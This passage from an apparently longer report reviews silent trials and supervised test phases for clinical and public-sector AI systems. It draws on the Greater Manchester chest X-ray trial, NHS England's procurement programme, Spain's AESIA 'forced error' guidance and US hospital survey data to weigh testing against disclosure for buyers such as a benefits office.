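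Connecting the model can take a lot of work. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for new cases on a schedule, sends them to the model, retries the ones that fail and keeps a log. Two hospitals in New York and a university in Munich used it for silent trials of a model that predicts from a microscope image whether a tumour has a particular mutation. The software may overlook a patient or fail to find the image, so a trial can go wrong before the model predicts anything. A correct prediction can also arrive too late to be useful. A benefits office would have similar problems if its fraud software couldn't read one employer's scanned payslips, and an accuracy figure based only on the files it could read wouldn't reflect them.

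According to *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a hospital should go live only if the results are good and it has set its acceptance criteria in advance, named the clinical and technical staff responsible, planned how to go back to the old system and written down the remaining risks.

A silent trial can expose a failure that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC had been 0.90 but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, on live cases. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. They corrected these problems, and the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests.

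A hospital that had bought this model as a black box would have noticed the drop just as quickly, because it needed only the predictions and the outcomes. Explaining the drop would have been harder, because the hospital would have had to know the ages of the patients in the training data to see that its own patients differed in age. A provider could state those ages in a single line without revealing the algorithm.

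Public services can run silent trials too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model meant to help decide who should receive rental assistance. In September 2022 the model listed the 100 people with the highest predicted risk of homelessness, while the existing process continued unchanged. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, about the share the researchers had expected. The existing process would have targeted few of the 100. The researchers planned a randomised trial as the next step, since a correct prediction doesn't prove that the assistance would have helped.

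### A commercial product in Greater Manchester

Hospitals in Greater Manchester ran a silent trial of software from an outside company, Annalise.ai. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which took place at seven NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. The software looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray, such as a lung mass, and can move suspicious X-rays up the queue for a radiologist to read. Each hospital has to decide beforehand which findings should move an X-ray up. If it chooses too many, the queue hardly changes, and if it chooses too few, some patients with cancer wait longer.

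Bramley and colleagues ran the software on old X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. They also ran it silently on 13,802 new X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024. They did not follow up the new patients but assumed that 1 percent had a cancer visible on the X-ray. The table compares three possible settings.

| | 18 findings most closely linked to cancer | All 41 high-priority findings | 32 findings chosen by clinicians |
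|---|---|---|---|
| Known cancers flagged, of 1,282 | 1,164 (90.8%) | 1,247 (97.3%) | 1,229 (95.9%) |
| New X-rays moved up the queue, of 13,802 | 1,490 (10.8%) | 5,234 (37.9%) | 2,987 (21.6%) |
| Prioritised X-rays per cancer found | 12 | 39 | 23 |

Radiologists, radiographers and chest physicians from the seven trusts chose the 32 findings in the last column. Adding the other nine would have caught about two more cancers among the new X-rays, but moved another 2,247 X-rays up the queue. The hospitals could see this trade-off in a spreadsheet before the software affected any patients. The results also went into the safety case that an English hospital has to approve before such a system goes live.

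The trial needed no access to the algorithm, but it depended on the software reporting 124 separate findings, which let the clinicians use their own knowledge. Curved spines and thinning bones, for example, were more common in the cancer group, and Bramley and colleagues attributed this to age, since those patients were twelve years older on average. A single risk score would have hidden the pattern. Similarly, the fraud software would be easier to oversee if it reported "irregular earnings" and "recent move" separately, although this would make the formula easier to copy.

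The trial behind the 95.9 percent figure can't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss, because its cancer group included only patients whose original radiologist had reported something abnormal. Bramley and colleagues also measured the results on the same X-rays the clinicians had used to choose the findings, which they acknowledge is calibration, not independent validation. The paper's affiliations include Annalise.ai and the company that supplied the platform. The trial still has value, but a hospital elsewhere should repeat it on its own patients.

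### What the reviews found

Silent trials have become fairly common in medicine. Campanella and colleagues cite a scoping review (a survey of the research in a field) that identified 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found researchers running silent trials use different terms, report different things and have no formal guidance.

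Researchers often measure how well a medical AI system predicts and ignore the people who use it. Several reviews, none of them limited to silent trials, have counted how often this happens:

- Of 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, 32 reported only technical performance. Six reported how often clinicians used the system, and four how often they overrode its alerts, which ranged from 12 to 38 percent.
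- Of 38 studies in *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, eleven surveyed clinicians in some way. Only one used an established scale for measuring how easy a system is to use.
- *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* covers a much narrower field with just six studies. One described the users. None reported whether the AI's recommendations, technical faults or users' mistakes had led to errors.

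Of these figures, the override rates are the most relevant to oversight, but they are hard to interpret. A rate of 12 percent could mean that the alerts were good or that clinicians had stopped questioning them. To tell the difference, researchers would have to record whether the overridden alerts were wrong.

In a silent trial, the lack of data on users is partly unavoidable because nobody is using the system yet. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that silent use can test a system's accuracy, speed and reliability, but can't directly show whether it saves pathologists any work. A silent trial can't reveal automation bias either. El Arab and colleagues include a study that recorded a probable case, but the system in that study was already in live use.

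### Letting the users see the outputs

The radiologists who read the Manchester X-rays got no practice with the software because they never saw its findings. The clinicians who chose the settings will have learned something about how it behaves, but a radiologist on another shift would start without that knowledge. To prepare its overseers, a hospital has to add a supervised stage in which they can see the outputs, or show them the outputs after they have made their own decisions.

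Singapore General Hospital tested a chatbot that answers questions about preparing patients for surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how five nurses and five junior doctors first learned what the chatbot could and couldn't do. They then treated patients as usual, asking a senior doctor when necessary. They could put the question to the chatbot only after making a final decision. If they had consulted a senior doctor, they recorded whether the chatbot's answer agreed with the doctor's.

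This closely resembles the silent trial proposed for the benefits office. The chatbot couldn't influence the decisions, but ten future users compared its answers with their own judgement on real patients. The users also chose what to ask, which suits a chatbot but would be a mistake with fraud scores, because a caseworker who looked up only the interesting cases would misjudge the error rate. The hospital's procedure also didn't test whether the users would catch a wrong answer once they were allowed to rely on the chatbot. Planted errors, or training with the kind of failures that helped students in the spacecraft experiments, could address this.

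Visible outputs can also reveal technical faults. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, introduced a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and shows a red, yellow or green alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that staff who watched clinicians at work found the computer system was often too slow for the alerts to arrive in time, a problem that earlier testing had missed. Even an accurate warning is of little use to an overseer who receives it after the patient has left.

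Penda also ran the tool silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it. Penda could then see which alerts those clinicians would have received and compare them with colleagues who did see the alerts. A large benefits office could do the same by showing the scores to only half its caseworkers for a few months.

For AI agents, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends adding a step between the silent stage and live use. The hospital would test whether users understand the system and its controls, and whether they are prone to automation bias or tire of its alerts. If the results met the criteria, a pilot could begin with limited permissions for the agent, a person approving its actions, and a fallback that staff have already tried out. This order is sensible, but the paper only recommends it and does not report a trial.

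### Spain's sandbox

AESIA's guide to human oversight, last revised in December 2025, came out of Spain's pilot regulatory sandbox. Sandbox participants, technical advisers, likely enforcement authorities and a group of experts contributed to it. The guide is not binding, and AESIA intends to update it to reflect the EU's changes to the AI Act.

The most useful part for a test phase is the "forced error" mode, a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The provider builds it and makes it available only in test environments so that it can't harm anyone. The deployer uses it before the system goes live, and again as training, to see whether the future overseers notice the errors. In one of AESIA's examples, a system proposes how much aid to give a family. In forced error mode it suggests an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this,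 mark it as wrong and enter the correct range.

The caseworker could do this exercise without knowing the formula. It would be cheaper for her office than planting errors by hand, because every customer could use the same function. But the provider chooses the errors and may not think of the cannery's autumn wages, so the office should be able to add its own.

AESIA also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person decided. An office with these records could count how often its caseworkers override the software and later check whether the overrides were right.

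But AESIA doesn't offer practice as a substitute for disclosure. Its guide says that people can't monitor a system without knowing how it is designed and built, and that they must be able to interpret its reasoning as well as its results. AESIA expects overseers' training to cover the design measures the provider has taken. The guide doesn't discuss what should happen if the provider wants to keep the design secret.

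The guide is also weak evidence about what happened in the sandbox. It doesn't name the companies or describe their systems, and its examples are invented for teaching, so readers can't learn what the companies disclosed, whether future overseers took part or how many forced errors anyone caught. The authorities clearly thought the method worth recommending, but the guide doesn't show how well it worked, which a town would want to know.

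### A national programme for chest X-rays and scans

A public programme in England left a much fuller record. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional networks, covering 66 trusts, to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

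Each network set up a panel to choose a product for all its trusts. The panels included radiologists and radiographers, so some of the people who would later work with the AI had a say in the choice. Between four and nine companies applied to each network. Several panel members said the information the companies supplied did not help them make an informed choice, because there was too much of it and some was too technical. Some also doubted their own ability to tell the products apart. The companies rarely adapted their proposals to local computer systems, although the panels had described these. Ramsay and colleagues mention that a demonstration on the hospital's own system might have helped.

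This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can fail even when a provider is willing. The companies were competing for contracts and had good reason to explain their systems, yet experienced clinicians were still unsure after reading the documents. The documents may still have been useful, since an engineer might have found important things in them, and some networks coped by asking each panel member to read only the parts in their own field.

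The trusts prepared for live use after the networks had chosen a product. Project teams tested the AI on old images and ran it in shadow mode. Eight networks planned to train a few clinicians as "super users" who would then teach their colleagues. In the sessions that Ramsay and colleagues observed, the supplier's staff demonstrated on the local system how the product marks suspicious areas and displays its confidence level. They stressed that clinicians must finish their own reading before looking at the AI's. Ramsay and colleagues do not mention any practice on wrong outputs, so super users might not have learned what the product's mistakes look like.

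Checking who had been trained was also hard. At one site, access to the diagnostics system wasn't set individually, so the trust couldn't use logins to keep untrained staff away from the AI. It decided to keep a training log, but recognised that this would be much harder in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often. Some senior clinicians also worried about who would be accountable if the AI missed a disease, which the training didn't address.

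The programme changed how some hospitals work. One network sorted scans into critical, high and standard priority, and another introduced a reporting code that leads to an urgent CT scan within 72 hours if a radiologist strongly suspects cancer. But the rollout took longer than planned. NHS England had expected hospitals to start using the AI in December 2023, but the first didn't start until May 2024. By June 2025 it was running in 43 of the 66 trusts. Staff had to fit the work around patient care, each trust had its own approval forms and computer systems, and companies that had lost the competition challenged the decisions. Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues couldn't study how clinicians used the AI from day to day.

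### Who can afford to test

Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. About 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had checked for bias, as Healthcare Dive reported in 2025. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full silent trial to a brief check in a spreadsheet.

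Hospitals were more likely to have tested their models if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system, or had built the models themselves. Hospitals that bought models tested less, even though they depend much more on testing than hospitals that can inspect models they built. This is a problem for anyone who wants testing to replace disclosure. The buyers may have trusted the vendor's figures or had nobody who could do the testing.

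The number of systems to test is growing quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81 percent of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Those hospitals used it for an average of nine of the 16 purposes in the survey. If each purpose needed its own three-month trial, running them one after another would take more than two years, and some of the first systems tested would probably have changed by the end. Hospitals will have to choose which systems get a full trial, and they should start with those whose mistakes are hard to reverse.

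Providers have limited resources as well. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interview sessions with companies and civil society groups about the AI Act, and a workshop with 15 participants. Companies generally supported the Act's aims but complained of uncertainty, tight deadlines, too few resources and a lack of official contacts who could answer questions. The responses they described included avoiding high-risk products and deliberately not complying. The burden fell hardest on smaller firms.

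The interviews were about the Act as a whole, so they can't show how many providers would refuse a test phase. The sample was small, and the German AI Association supported the study. The high-risk duties have since been postponed, which eases the deadlines but doesn't add staff. A small company already struggling with its paperwork may find it hard to answer a caseworker's questions for three months.

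Most of the published trials come from institutions with unusual resources, which limits how far they can guide a benefits office. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model on its own computers for six months and 1,052 admissions to predict how long children with heart conditions would stay. The Manchester team could link a regional cancer registry to its X-ray archive. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies that met their criteria, most of them from rich countries and many from radiology, where departments are used to working with software.

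In several of these trials, the testers had also developed or refined the model, so they knew what it was supposed to do and could repair it when it failed. Their results are good evidence that silent trials find faults, but weaker evidence that a customer with black-box access could run one equally well. Organisations also have little reason to publish a trial they abandoned for lack of time. The published record therefore probably makes testing look easier than it would be for a town with two IT staff.

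Penda's clinics and McLeod Health, a non-academic health system in the United States, are exceptions. McLeod wanted software that listens to a consultation and writes the medical notes. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes how it invited four companies to a live simulation with a patient in 2024, and later ran a 90-day pilot. In the English programme, by contrast, the shadow runs came after the networks had made their choice. A town could follow McLeod's example by asking every bidder to score the same few hundred archived claims, with the names removed. This would take far less work than a silent trial, and the town could still reject a product that did badly.
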